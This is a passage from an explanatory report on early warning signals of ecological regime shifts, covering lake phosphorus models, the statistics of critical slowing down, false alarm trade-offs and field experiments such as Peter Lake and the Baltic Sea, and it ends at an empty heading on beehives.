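| Farm soil | 70 years (slow response) | about 5 years | 65 years short |

Even with faster decisions, the warning would be too short for farm phosphorus, because the rapid response already assumes that managers act at once and end all additions within two years. The warning is long enough for the industrial source, but governments have already largely dealt with sources of that kind. *Shifting regional development scenarios amplify legacy phosphorus threats to water quality* describes how better wastewater treatment and phosphorus-free detergents have greatly reduced such pollution.

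In this model, farm phosphorus is the driver that takes longest to control, and its warning is short mainly because it is so noisy. The model multiplies the flow from the soil by a random factor each year, so the flow varies by about 36 percent. When the flow quadruples from 0.3 to 1.2 grams, the swings quadruple too and hide the first small bursts of recycling. In the industrial runs, the flow from the soil stays at 0.3, so the same bursts stand out.

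Both of the available times are probably optimistic, because for each indicator Contamin and Ellison reported results for the FAC that gave the lowest error over hundreds of simulated lakes. A manager has only one lake and must choose the FAC before knowing what will happen to that lake.

### Why the study also gives figures of 20 and 60 years

Contamin and Ellison's abstract gives a lower requirement of at least 20 years of warning to bring the risk of a shift below 5 percent, if managers can act rapidly and intensively. This figure most likely refers to rapid action on industrial discharge, since slow action on discharge needed 30 years. It cannot refer to farm phosphorus, for which even rapid action needed 35. A news item from their institute, Harvard Forest (2009), gives 25 to 40 years under realistic management, but only to bring the risk below 50 percent. The figures differ because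 they are for different speeds of action and different levels of risk.

The study's longest warning requirement for industrial discharge comes from an example in which a company wants to discharge phosphorus into a clear lake that already receives some from farms. The manager controls only the company's discharge and lets it grow steadily while checking SPEC every year. When the alarm sounds, the manager stops the growth and holds the total phosphorus input at 90 percent of its level at that moment, cutting the discharge whenever farm runoff rises.

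This policy was safe if the alarm came long before the shift would have happened. The risk began to climb steeply once the warning fell to about 60 years, and at about 30 years a shift was almost certain. Yet 30 years was enough for the slow response in the earlier test. This policy needs more warning because it cuts the input by only a tenth, whereas the slow response halves it. The lake therefore stays close to its threshold indefinitely, and one very wet year can cause a shift.

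Contamin and Ellison varied the conditions of this example one at a time, again with 500 runs for each. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a shift.

| What they varied | Favourable | Standard | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in inputs | 1.2% (low) | 21% | 53% (high) |
| Initial farm additions | 10% (0.2 grams a year) | 23% (0.3) | 36% (0.4) |
| Time for total input to double | 18% (60 years) | 19% (40 years) | 35% (20 years) |
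| FAC | 1.2% (5) | 19% (10) | 67% (20) |
| Input allowed after the alarm | 2% (75%) | 18% (90%) | 69% (100%) |

The standard settings are the same in every row, so the spread from 18 to 23 percent shows how much the results vary by chance. The manager has no control over the first two conditions but can choose the other three. Lowering FAC from 10 to 5 cut the risk from 19 percent to 1.2 percent, because the alarm came earlier. Reducing the input to 75 percent instead of 90 cut the risk to 2 percent with no extra warning. With either choice, the company may discharge less in the end. Slowing the growth of the discharge helped only up to a point, and lengthening the doubling time from 40 to 60 years made almost no difference.

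### Acting after it is too late to prevent the shift

Some of the simulated managers acted too late to keep the lake clear, but they still shortened the time it spent green. The earlier they acted, the sooner it recovered. Contamin and Ellison therefore recommended acting even when prevention is no longer possible. But Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that phosphorus that has not yet washed out of Mendota's watershed will probably cause problems for centuries.

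Carpenter expected reducing soil erosion to help most, but the simulated managers could cut only the phosphorus that farmers add. Erosion control lowers c, the share of the soil's phosphorus that reaches the water. By the model's equations, lowering c by a fifth would immediately reduce the flow of phosphorus into the water by a fifth, while a complete ban on new phosphorus would take more than 190 years to do the same. Managers therefore need the 35 years of warning if they act only on fertiliser and manure. A programme that also kept soil on the fields might need much less.

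Phosphorus stored in the soil is not the main source everywhere, either. *Legacy P and water quality perspective* (Stackpoole, 2026) reviews studies of American rivers and describes watersheds where the yearly surplus of phosphorus had shrunk but the amount in the river had not. Old phosphorus was probably not a significant source there. Stackpoole suspects a change in land management, such as removing a strip of plants along the bank that had kept phosphorus out of the river. If so, replanting the strip could work much faster than waiting for the soil's phosphorus to run down.

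### How far the figures apply to real lakes

All of these figures come from one model, with parameter values from one lake. The simulated lake also starts out clear, which Mendota is not, so the figures of 35 and 70 years do not estimate how much time Mendota has left. Clean Lakes Alliance's *State of the Lakes* (2026) gives Mendota's median surface phosphorus for July and August 2025 as 0.033 milligrams per litre, against a goal of 0.024 or lower.

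The simulated inputs rise in a straight line, as in the rule from the first section, while real ones depend on crop prices, new regulations and the growth of towns. Contamin and Ellison state in their abstract that the required warning grows exponentially as action becomes slower or weaker, but three responses are too few to establish whether the growth is exponential.

The model has no observation error, so its managers know exactly how much phosphorus is in the water. Contamin and Ellison considered this a minor problem because phosphorus is fairly easy to measure. Sampling frequency may be a bigger problem, since the two best indicators use 36 values from every summer. Researchers sample Lake Mendota every two weeks or every month, depending on the measurement, so they collect far fewer values.

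*Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* (Singh, Quinn and colleagues, 2018) did include measurement error, in a simpler lake model with a single store of phosphorus. The researchers gave four statistical methods the correct equation but overly optimistic initial estimates of how much pollution the lake could absorb, and each method revised them using yearly measurements. Emissions rose every 20 years, and after year 45 even stopping all emissions could not save the lake.

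Two of the methods gave a weak but correct signal that grew stronger over time. For the first two decades, a third increasingly indicated that the lake was safe, but this trend reversed as the water began to change. Averaged over ten sets of simulated measurements, none of the four showed with certainty by year 45 that the shift was coming. In a comparison run with low, constant emissions, all four failed to identify the lake's true properties even after 100 years, because many different lakes would have produced the same measurements. The measurements became informative only as the lake approached the shift, when managers had little time left to use them.

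## Why do warning statistics rise so late?

The indicators in the fishery and lake models rose late partly because recovery slows gradually for most of the approach to a fold, then sharply near the end. Most of the change that an indicator could detect therefore comes shortly before the threshold. Managers also need years of measurements to tell a real rise from chance, and the system keeps moving toward the threshold while they collect them.

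### How recovery slows near a fold

The simplest equation that shows this is

dx/dt = m − x²

It is the overshoot equation from the fishery section with its signs reversed. Higher values of x are now healthier, and m is the distance left to the threshold. While m is positive, the system rests at x = √m. If a storm pushes it a small distance u away, substituting x = √m + u gives

du/dt = −2√m × u − u²

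For a small u the last term is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks at a rate of α = 2√m, the recovery rate. A fraction exp(−2√m) of it remains after a year. If random shocks keep arriving, the same fraction is the autocorrelation between one yearly measurement and the next:

ρ = exp(−2√m)

The variance is σ²/(2α), or σ²/(4√m), where σ measures the size of the shocks. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the same relationships to look for signs that a major system of Atlantic currents is losing stability.

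Now let m fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 100 years.

| Years left | m | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 10.0 |

Half of the loss in recovery rate comes in the last 25 years, and almost a third of the total loss comes in the last 10. The autocorrelation rises only from 0.14 to 0.24 over the first 50 years.

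### When a manager could detect the rise

Suppose a manager has 20 yearly measurements and knows from older records that the healthy autocorrelation is 0.135. An estimate from n measurements has a standard error of about

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

With ρ at 0.135 and n at 20, the standard error is 0.22. If the manager sounds the alarm when the estimate is two standard errors above the healthy value, the alarm level is 0.135 + 2 × 0.22, or about 0.58. Setting exp(−2√m) equal to 0.58 gives √m = 0.27 and m = 0.075. Since m falls by 0.01 a year, the autocorrelation reaches the alarm level about seven and a half years before the threshold.

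Seven and a half years of warning would be barely enough for the first section's example programme, which needs seven years if there is no system inertia. But the seven and a half years is optimistic. Only about half of such lakes would give an estimate above the alarm level by then, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To catch nine lakes in ten, the manager would have to wait until the true autocorrelation reached about 0.76, less than two years before the threshold. If the manager had to estimate the healthy value from another 20 measurements, the alarm level itself would have to be about 0.76.

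Averaging delays the signal further. The 20 measurements take about 20 years to collect, and the early ones are taken when the lake is healthier. Over the final 20 years before the threshold, the autocorrelation averages about 0.56, which is still below the alarm level. The later years weigh more in the estimate because their swings are larger, but the alarm would still come only about a year before the lake crosses the threshold. In the Atlantic study, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a 50-year window and assigned each result to its middle year, so their estimate from data up to 2020 describes conditions around 1995.

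The system also lags behind its resting point as that point moves. In the example, this lag alone would delay the alarm from seven and a half years before the threshold to about six. The lag matters much more when the driver changes fast. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated the same equation 10,000 times, with m falling from 1 to −1 in only 15 units of time. Variance and autocorrelation across all the simulations rose steeply, but only long after m had passed zero. The rise was far smaller when Lohmann estimated the indicators from one record at a time, as an observer of a real system must, and removing an unknown trend from each window shrank it further.

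*Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) notes that in nonbiological systems, the speed of a transition partly determines how strong its warning signals are. In the worked example, if m fell to zero in 20 years instead of 100, the autocorrelation would reach 0.58 only a year and a half before the threshold, and the 20-year record would cover the entire decline.

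### What more data would change

More frequent sampling gives much earlier warning in this example, up to a point. A healthy lake with a recovery rate of 2 recovers from 86 percent of a disturbance within a year, so yearly measurements miss most of each recovery. With monthly measurements over the same 20-year window, the alarm level corresponds to a recovery rate of about 1.06, which the lake reaches 28 years before the threshold. Averaging over the window reduces the lead time to about 18 years.

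Weekly measurements would add only about two years. Once the samples are close together, the standard error of the recovery rate is roughly

√(2α/W)

where W is the length of the record in years. The number of samples does not appear in it. Even continuous measurement over 20 years could not bring the alarm forward to more than about 31 years before the threshold, before any allowance for averaging. A whole-lake experiment fits this pattern: *Time scale of resilience loss* reports similar changes in autocorrelation at sampling intervals from five minutes to two days.

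Lengthening the record to 80 yearly measurements halves the standard error and lowers the alarm level to 0.36, but the window then includes years when the lake was much healthier. The alarm would come about four years before the threshold instead of one. Old records are more useful for establishing the healthy value than for detecting the change.

Variance gives an earlier warning than autocorrelation here. With 20 yearly samples, its standard error is about 32 percent of its value, so the alarm level is a rise of 64 percent. The lake reaches that level 37 years before the threshold, but averaging over the samples delays the alarm to about 28 years before. Stronger shocks also raise the variance, and storms a little over a quarter stronger would set off this alarm.

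Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also found that variance was a better warning statistic than autocorrelation for the Atlantic currents. In their simulated 110-year approach to the threshold, a 50-year window could reveal a rise in variance from roughly 47 years before the threshold. Autocorrelation would have needed a 75-year window at that point. Variance stopped being useful about 16 years before the threshold, because from then on a random shock would, on average, tip the system in less time than the window covers.

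### Signals that other processes hide

The worked example has a single variable, and the manager measures exactly the one that is losing stability. A lake has many variables, and most of them may recover as fast as ever. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, worked out what happens when the measured quantity mixes the weakening process with a stable one. The stable process adds a constant amount to the variance:

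variance = A/√m + B

The weakening process contributes A/√m, and the stable one contributes B. As m approaches zero, the first term always becomes larger than the second, so the signal eventually appears, but how early depends on B.

The paper uses a 50 percent rise in variance as an illustrative alarm level. In the same 100-year decline, the variance reaches that level 44 years before the threshold if B is zero, 25 years before if the two processes contribute equally at the start, and less than 3 years before if the stable process contributes nine times as much.

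A manager who did not know about the stable process would also misjudge how far away the threshold was. With equal contributions, a 50 percent rise would suggest it was 44 years away when it was really 25. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence that a system is far from a threshold.

Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals do not appear at all in some fairly simple ecological models. They traced this to the direction in which the system weakens. If the measured populations barely move in that direction, their fluctuations reveal little about the weakening. Choosing a better measurement requires knowing the mathematical structure of the approaching collapse, which, they observe, ecologists often learn only afterwards.

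Lohmann describes a similar problem for the Atlantic. In several climate models, the volume of water the currents carry gives no early warning, although it clearly distinguishes a working circulation from a collapsed one. Searching through many variables for one whose warning statistics do rise risks finding one that rose by chance. Studies of one simulated collapse found as many regions and variables with a significant fall in variability as with a large increase.

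### The trade-off between missed and false alarms

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between missed and false alarms, which FAC controlled in the lake model. To draw one, a researcher applies an indicator to many systems that are approaching a threshold and many that are not, then varies the alarm level. Each level gives one point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of collapses caught on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect indicator and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

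Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, drew these curves for three records: a simulated population (40 measurements), a laboratory population of water fleas (16), and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation (121). They fitted two models to each record, one stable and one approaching a fold, and simulated each model 500 times. They then compared two methods of telling the two models' simulations apart.

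The first method measured the rising trend in the variance with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a quantity always rises and −1 if it always falls. The second compared likelihoods to measure how much better the approaching model explains a record than the stable model does.

| Record | Method | Collapses caught at 5% false alarms | False alarms when 90% of collapses are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | Variance trend | 25% | 49% |
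| Simulated population | Likelihood | 61% | 55% |
| Water fleas | Variance trend | 5% | 81% |
| Water fleas | Likelihood | 34% | 35% |
| Ice core | Variance trend | 5.4% | 93% |
| Ice core | Likelihood | 100% | 0% |

The variance trend did about as well as guessing for the water fleas and the ice core. One reason is that neighbouring windows share most of their data, so an indicator can drift upwards for a long time by chance. In one simulation of a stable system, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for a strong warning.

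The likelihood method's perfect score on the ice core came from simulations that followed the equations the method assumes. Boettiger and Hastings call this a best case, so the score does not show that the method could predict a real glaciation. On the simulated population, the method caught far more collapses than the variance trend when few false alarms were allowed, but it gave slightly more false alarms when the aim was to catch 90 percent of collapses.

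Even a fairly good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 lakes are approaching a threshold, and managers use the likelihood method with the first pair of error rates for the simulated population. They catch 61 of the 100, but they also get false alarms from 95 (5 percent) of the other 1,900. Only 39 percent of the alarms are then correct, compared with 21 percent for the variance trend. The honey bee study *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) also distinguishes the probability of a signal before a collapse from the probability a manager needs, which is that of a collapse after a signal.

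### Why past collapses make indicators look better

Researchers have often tested indicators on historical records that end in a collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings showed that choosing records this way can produce warning signals even when the system was not slowly failing. The title refers to a mistake in criminal trials. In a 1968 California case, a prosecutor's expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The jury convicted a man who matched, although in a large population several innocent people might match too. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction.

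Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held all conditions constant, so any collapse happened by chance, not because changing conditions had pushed the population toward a threshold. For the 266 runs that collapsed, they calculated variance and autocorrelation over the period just before the collapse. Both indicators were more likely to rise in these runs than in the simulations as a whole.

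A stable population tends strongly to return to its usual size, so it can reach the critical size only through a quick series of losses. These losses raise both warning statistics even though recovery has not slowed. The autocorrelation rises because each count resembles the one before, and the variance rises because the counts move far from their average.

The alarms were misleading even though these populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to die out when the indicators rose. A forecaster who predicted collapse at that point would usually have been wrong. Removing the final decline from the data does not solve the problem, because with real data nobody knows exactly where the chance excursion began. The likelihood approach was less vulnerable in this test and found no approaching threshold in any of the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings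 do not consider it immune.

Experiments avoid this bias if researchers keep every replicate, including the ones that do not collapse. For a system that nobody can replicate, Du Plessis and colleagues discuss combining the signal with a prior estimate of the probability that the system is approaching a threshold. That estimate can come from simulations, evidence from the distant past or expert judgement.

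### Why a warning needs a time limit

A forecast that a lake will collapse one day can never be proved false, because the collapse may still be to come. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can measure the skill of a warning only if it has a time horizon, such as a collapse within 20 years. They can then compare sensitivity, the share of collapses within the horizon that the warning predicted, with specificity, the share of other cases in which there was no alarm. Informedness, the sum of the two minus 1, is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect warning. For the simulated population in the table, with 5 percent false alarms, it is 0.20 for the variance trend and 0.56 for the likelihood method.

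Whether an alarm is correct depends on the horizon. An alarm seven and a half years before a threshold is correct for a 10-year horizon but false for a 5-year one. It is also correct for a 20-year horizon, but in that case alarms should have sounded throughout the preceding 12 years and were missed.

In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues tested how prediction skill changes with the forecast horizon. Near a fold, α² equals 4m, so it falls linearly if the driver moves at a constant rate. They estimated α² from each simulated record, extended its trend to the end of the horizon, and predicted a shift if the extrapolated value fell below a chosen level. The driver rose from 0 to either 1 or 3, with the threshold at 2, so about half of the runs shifted. Predictions were good close to the threshold and over short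 horizons, but they quickly got worse as the horizon lengthened, even in this ideal case.

The method did worse when the driver could reverse. In one simulation, the driver rose to just below the threshold and then fell. Recovery did slow, but the extended line predicted a shift that never came. Ashwin and colleagues also describe a system with two thresholds in a row, where the trend before the first can't reliably predict the second. In another case, the process approaching its threshold was not at first the slowest to recover, so the estimated recovery rate showed little trend until shortly before the crossing.

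### How cascades shorten a warning

The steady trend that this method needs can also disappear when a slow system drives a fast one, as in Sinet and colleagues' overshoot examples. Ashwin and colleagues call the slow system upstream and the fast one downstream. An outside driver may take a century to push the upstream system towards its threshold, but once that system tips, it may shift in only a few years, and the pressure on the downstream system changes just as fast.

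If the downstream system also tips during those years, its warning can last only about as long as the upstream shift. Suppose a shoreline forest dries out slowly for 100 years and then dies within 5, and the lake's food web collapses while the trees are dying. Measurements of the fish could give at most about 5 years of warning, less than the 7 the example programme requires.

The remaining warning depends on how the two systems are linked. When the pressure on the downstream system followed the upstream system's condition throughout, Ashwin and colleagues could still predict the downstream shift with some skill, though less well than the upstream one. When the pressure changed only while the upstream system was tipping, predictions made before that were no better than chance. They give the Greenland Ice Sheet and the Atlantic currents as a possible example of the second case, since meltwater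 flow into the ocean would be greatest while the ice sheet was collapsing.

The upstream system can still give a useful warning of its own shift. Monitoring the forest would therefore give a lake manager more time to act, provided someone already knew the two were connected.

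## How much warning have real ecosystems given?

The calculations so far mostly concern simulated lakes, where the researcher knows the equations. Real ecosystems are harder to test because they rarely collapse where the right instruments are already in place. A group of American ecologists, including Carpenter, got around this by deliberately pushing small lakes towards a shift. Their experiments produced clear warnings, some of them weeks or months ahead. Ordinary monitoring records have given much weaker warnings.

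### Adding bass to a lake of small fish

Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in the upper peninsula of Michigan, were a single hourglass-shaped lake until an earthen dike separated them for research. Peter covers 2.7 hectares and Paul 1.7, according to *Time scale of resilience loss*. Water flows from Paul into Peter, so whatever researchers add to Peter stays out of Paul. Paul serves as a reference lake, an untouched neighbour with the same weather.

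In 2008, small fish dominated Peter Lake and ate its zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues added 12 bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 that July (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). They expected the small fish to hide in the shallows, gather in shoals and then decline. Larger zooplankton would become dominant and eat more algae, and the amount of algae would fluctuate until the new food web settled.

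Peter Lake changed much as the researchers expected. The bass bred in 2009, and by the end of August there were about 1,280 young bass. By mid-August 2010, the lake's small fish, zooplankton and algae were at levels similar to those in Paul Lake, where bass already dominated.

Floating sensors in both lakes recorded chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. The researchers also took daily chlorophyll values and calculated their variance and recovery rate over the preceding 28 days. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of 2009, and the recovery rate was close to zero from about 4 to 29 July, 13 months before the food web settled. The ratio of slow to fast variation had already risen in late summer 2008, after the first dozen bass were added. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) confirms that Paul Lake gave no warnings.

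Ryan Batt, then a researcher in Carpenter's group, looked for the best quantity to measure by setting statistical limits for each candidate and recording the day it first set off an alarm. The Center for Limnology's *Early Warning Indicators Predict Ecological “Cliff”* reports that some alarms came more than a year before the major shift. Simple measurements such as chlorophyll and oxygen worked best. Estimates of whole-lake processes, which took far more calculation, were very poor indicators.

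The 13-month figure overstates the time a manager would have had, because it runs to the end of the shift rather than to the crossing of the threshold, and nobody knows when Peter Lake crossed it. The young bass that completed the shift had probably hatched by July 2009, so removing all the added adults then would have left the young in the lake. The useful lead time may have been much shorter than 13 months, or even zero. Carpenter and colleagues state that the warnings were discernible during the transition, and that they did not design the experiment to test whether the transition was still reversible.

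### Fertilising lakes until the algae bloomed

The group then studied a faster change that they could repeat. They added phosphorus and nitrogen to lakes to cause blooms of cyanobacteria, the often toxic microbes also called blue-green algae. A bloom can end within a season, so it is less lasting than the regime shifts in the earlier models, but it is similarly abrupt and harmful.

For *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) fertilised Peter Lake and nearby Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, adding 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre to each lake daily. An indicator counted as a warning when it rose more than two standard deviations above its value in Paul Lake. Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days. The standard deviation and autocorrelation of its algal pigments had both risen more than 55 days before the bloom,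 within about the first two weeks of fertilising.

Tuesday Lake never had a cyanobacteria bloom, but its autocorrelation rose about 14 days after fertilising began. At that point, a manager who watched only autocorrelation could not have told the two lakes apart. The standard deviation in Tuesday Lake did not rise until day 80, when algae increased modestly. The researchers counted Tuesday Lake as a correct forecast of no bloom because they read the two indicators together.

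*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reported on six such fertilisations, counting each lake in each summer as one lake-year. Five of the six produced a bloom. In all but one instance, at least one indicator rose before chlorophyll peaked. The warnings came 1 to 61 days ahead, and larger blooms had more of them.

A range of 1 to 61 days is hard for a manager to plan around. One day may be enough to close a beach, but it is too short for almost any measure that reduces nutrients. The success rate is not strong evidence by itself, because five of the six lake-years ended in a bloom, and a forecaster who always predicted one would have been right five times out of six without measuring anything. The stronger evidence is that the indicators gave no warning in the reference lake, and that Wilkinson and colleagues could use them to rank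 the lakes correctly by resilience.

A later experiment tested how often the alarms were false. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combined data from a new fertilisation with records from earlier years, some with added nutrients and some without. Alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it was not. Alarms based on autocorrelation did no better than chance for any measured quantity.

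If a lake spends a tenth of its monitored days heading for a bloom, an alarm would be correct about 22 percent of the time with the lowest ratio and 48 percent with the highest. Such an alarm could justify extra sampling, but a manager might hesitate to impose an expensive restriction based on one.

The same study found that spatial indicators, which compare different parts of the lake at one time, gave little or no warning. But in an earlier experiment, described in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) mapped cyanobacteria with moving sensors and detected rising spatial variance and correlation before a bloom, with no such change in the reference lake. So an indicator that works in one experiment may fail in a very similar one.

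### Stopping the nutrients when the alarm sounded

*Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (Pace and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a warning would leave enough time to act, which none of the experiments above did. Pace and colleagues gradually enriched one lake with nutrients while monitoring two others, one that received no nutrients and one that received them continuously. They set limits for the indicators in advance and stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when the indicators exceeded those limits.

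Algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH then fell rapidly, and the lake became similar to the one without added nutrients. The lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. Pace said in UVA Today's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* that the alarms came more than two weeks before the bloom. Carpenter put the warning time at two to about six weeks in WisContext's *Study Shows Possible Way To Head Off Algal Blooms* (2016), compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

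This experiment is the most direct evidence that acting on an indicator can prevent a bloom, but it comes from one lake in one summer. It also doesn't show how late the researchers could have acted. Algae tend to decline in any lake when they stop receiving nutrients, whether or not the lake was near a threshold. The continuously enriched lake shows what happens when nutrients are never cut off. To find the deadline, researchers would need to stop adding nutrients to similar lakes at different times and see which ones still bloomed.

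### Why the Michigan lakes were a favourable test

The researchers had almost complete control of the driver because they added the nutrients themselves and could stop in a day. They had also set the limits in advance, so they had nothing left to debate when the warning came. In the rule L ≥ R + T/2 + S, the decision delay and the phase-out time were therefore both close to zero. System inertia was short too, judging by how quickly the algae declined. Two weeks of warning was ample for them, but even the rapid response to farm phosphorus in Contamin and Ellison's model needed 35 years.

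Pace gave the same condition, telling UVA Today that such systems can help "if rapid reductions of nutrient inputs or treatments for algae are possible". WisContext adds that the method may not stop blooms in large lakes with many nutrient sources, such as manure from numerous farms.

The reference lake made it much easier to identify the cause of the changes. A storm or a heatwave would have affected both Peter and Paul, so when only Peter's variance rose, the researchers could rule out the weather. Few managed lakes have a similar, undisturbed lake nearby for comparison.

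The sensors mattered because algae respond quickly. If a disturbance to the algae fades in three days, a 28-day window covers about nine recoveries, enough for a rough estimate of how fast the lake recovers. For a fish population that takes three years to recover, a manager would need 28 years of data to observe as many, and faster sensors would not shorten that wait. Carpenter acknowledged in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense, continuous monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

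Finally, the researchers knew that they were pushing the lake, and in which direction. Carpenter and colleagues said the conditions in the bass experiment were ideal for detection and that they had designed it to maximise the chance of finding a warning. Even so, *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data* describes nutrient additions in five different years that produced anything from no bloom to substantial blooms, depending on environmental and ecological conditions.

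Early warning indicators have had mixed success with algal blooms in lakes outside the experiments. *Ecosystem metabolism as an early warning indicator of lake algal blooms* (Tassone, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used monitoring data from eight American lakes. Statistics based on the lakes' metabolism, the production and use of oxygen by everything living in the water, detected 86 percent of blooms. Water temperature and chlorophyll were better indicators, which agrees with Batt's experience in Peter Lake. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes* examined shallow, nutrient-rich lakes, where the spatial variation of oxygen and pH gave no warning of a second bloom because algae were not the only organisms producing oxygen.

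### The Baltic Sea in the late 1980s

Researchers have had to rely on existing records to study shifts that unfold over years. Around 1988, the food web of the central Baltic Sea changed abruptly as the water became warmer, less salty and poorer in oxygen. Overfishing and nutrient pollution probably contributed. Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues (2012) asked in *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* whether monitoring could have revealed the change in advance.

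They chose two copepods, *Pseudocalanus* and *Acartia*, small crustaceans that young cod, herring and sprat eat. *Pseudocalanus* declined during the shift, while *Acartia* increased. Monitoring programmes had sampled both since 1960, a long record by ecological standards. The researchers applied several methods to the spring data and estimated how many years before 1988 each method could have given a warning.

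| Method | Possible warning | What the method showed |
|---|---|---|
| Variance over time | 1–2 years | Rose for both species, but stayed within its historical range until the shift |
| Autocorrelation over time | 0–1 year | Fell, although theory predicts a rise |
| Variance between sampling stations | 0–1 year | Rose a year ahead for *Pseudocalanus* only |
| Correlation between stations | 1 year | Changed for both species, possibly by chance |
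| Trend analysis | 1 year | Found nothing when the data for 1987 were missing |
| Shiftogram | 2–4 years | Changed 3–4 years ahead for *Pseudocalanus* and 2 for *Acartia* |

A shiftogram tests, for each year in a record, whether assuming a break in level or trend that year improves the fit. It gave the longest warning here, even when the researchers removed the post-shift data. However, its designers intended it to identify shifts, and it does not measure recovery. A related method, which also estimates the chance of a false alarm, gave a clear signal for *Pseudocalanus* before the shift but none for *Acartia* until 1990.

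The disagreement between variance and autocorrelation would have been a serious problem for a manager in 1987. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* observes that most published studies report little consistency between the signals they test. Waiting for the indicators to agree may delay action until after the shift, but acting on any single indicator will produce more false alarms. Lindegren and colleagues recommend using several methods together, but they had only one shift to study and no comparable sea that stayed stable, so they could not measure how often the combination would be wrong.

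These lead times also depend on the choice of end point. Lindegren and colleagues counted back from 1988, the start of a transition that lasted until 1993. Counting back from the end, as in the bass experiment, would have made every lead time five years longer without giving managers any more time to act. The shiftogram's 2 to 4 years, for example, would have become 7 to 9.

Even the longest warning might not have helped. Nobody could cool the Baltic or make it saltier. Its salinity and oxygen had fallen since the early 1980s because little water flowed in from the North Sea. Managers could have reduced fishing and nutrient pollution, but the study does not examine whether that would have been enough.

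### Records from nine lakes

Testing a method on a single shift can make it look better or worse than it is. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested indicators on plankton records from nine lakes, including both stable records and records with abrupt changes. The first section described the phosphorus problems of two of these lakes, Mendota and Washington.

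They first asked which of the abrupt changes had the features of a fold. At a fold, the plankton should jump in response to a small change in conditions, fall into two distinct states, and follow a different path when conditions reverse. They examined plant and animal plankton separately in each lake, and only four of the 18 cases met these criteria, including the plant plankton of Lake Washington. Lake Mendota's animal plankton changed abruptly over time, but without a matching jump in relation to temperature and nutrients.

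If most abrupt changes in lakes are not folds, a manager may see no warning of them even with perfect data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is uncertain. A record can show a fold's different return path only if conditions have partly reversed, so some of the other 14 cases may also have been folds.

They then measured how often each method correctly classified a record as approaching one of these transitions or not. The best method, which combined several species and added new data year by year, was right 71 percent of the time with yearly data and 59 percent with monthly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both figures included 50 percent, the accuracy of a coin toss. The traditional method, which looks for a rising trend in one species within a moving window, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data.

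EWSNet, a machine-learning model, was trained on simulated transitions. In the monthly data, one version flagged 92 percent of the records with a transition ahead, but it also flagged 80 percent of those without one. Its informedness, the measure introduced in the last section, was therefore only 0.12. The study had 44 records with a transition ahead and 242 without, so at these rates the model would give about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17 percent of its alarms would be right, compared with 15 percent if it gave an alarm on every record. Another version made the opposite mistake and missed 88 percent of the transitions.

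These results are close to a best case. O'Brien and colleagues tried many ways of removing trends and seasons from the data, and kept whichever gave the most correct predictions for the records with transitions. They also used data right up to the transition. A manager who needed ten years of warning could not have used the last ten years of each record, and half of the records were no more than 17 years long.

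They applied the methods without first working out which species should respond most strongly in each lake. Better knowledge of a lake might improve the results, but few managers have a model that could provide it.

### Ten beehives

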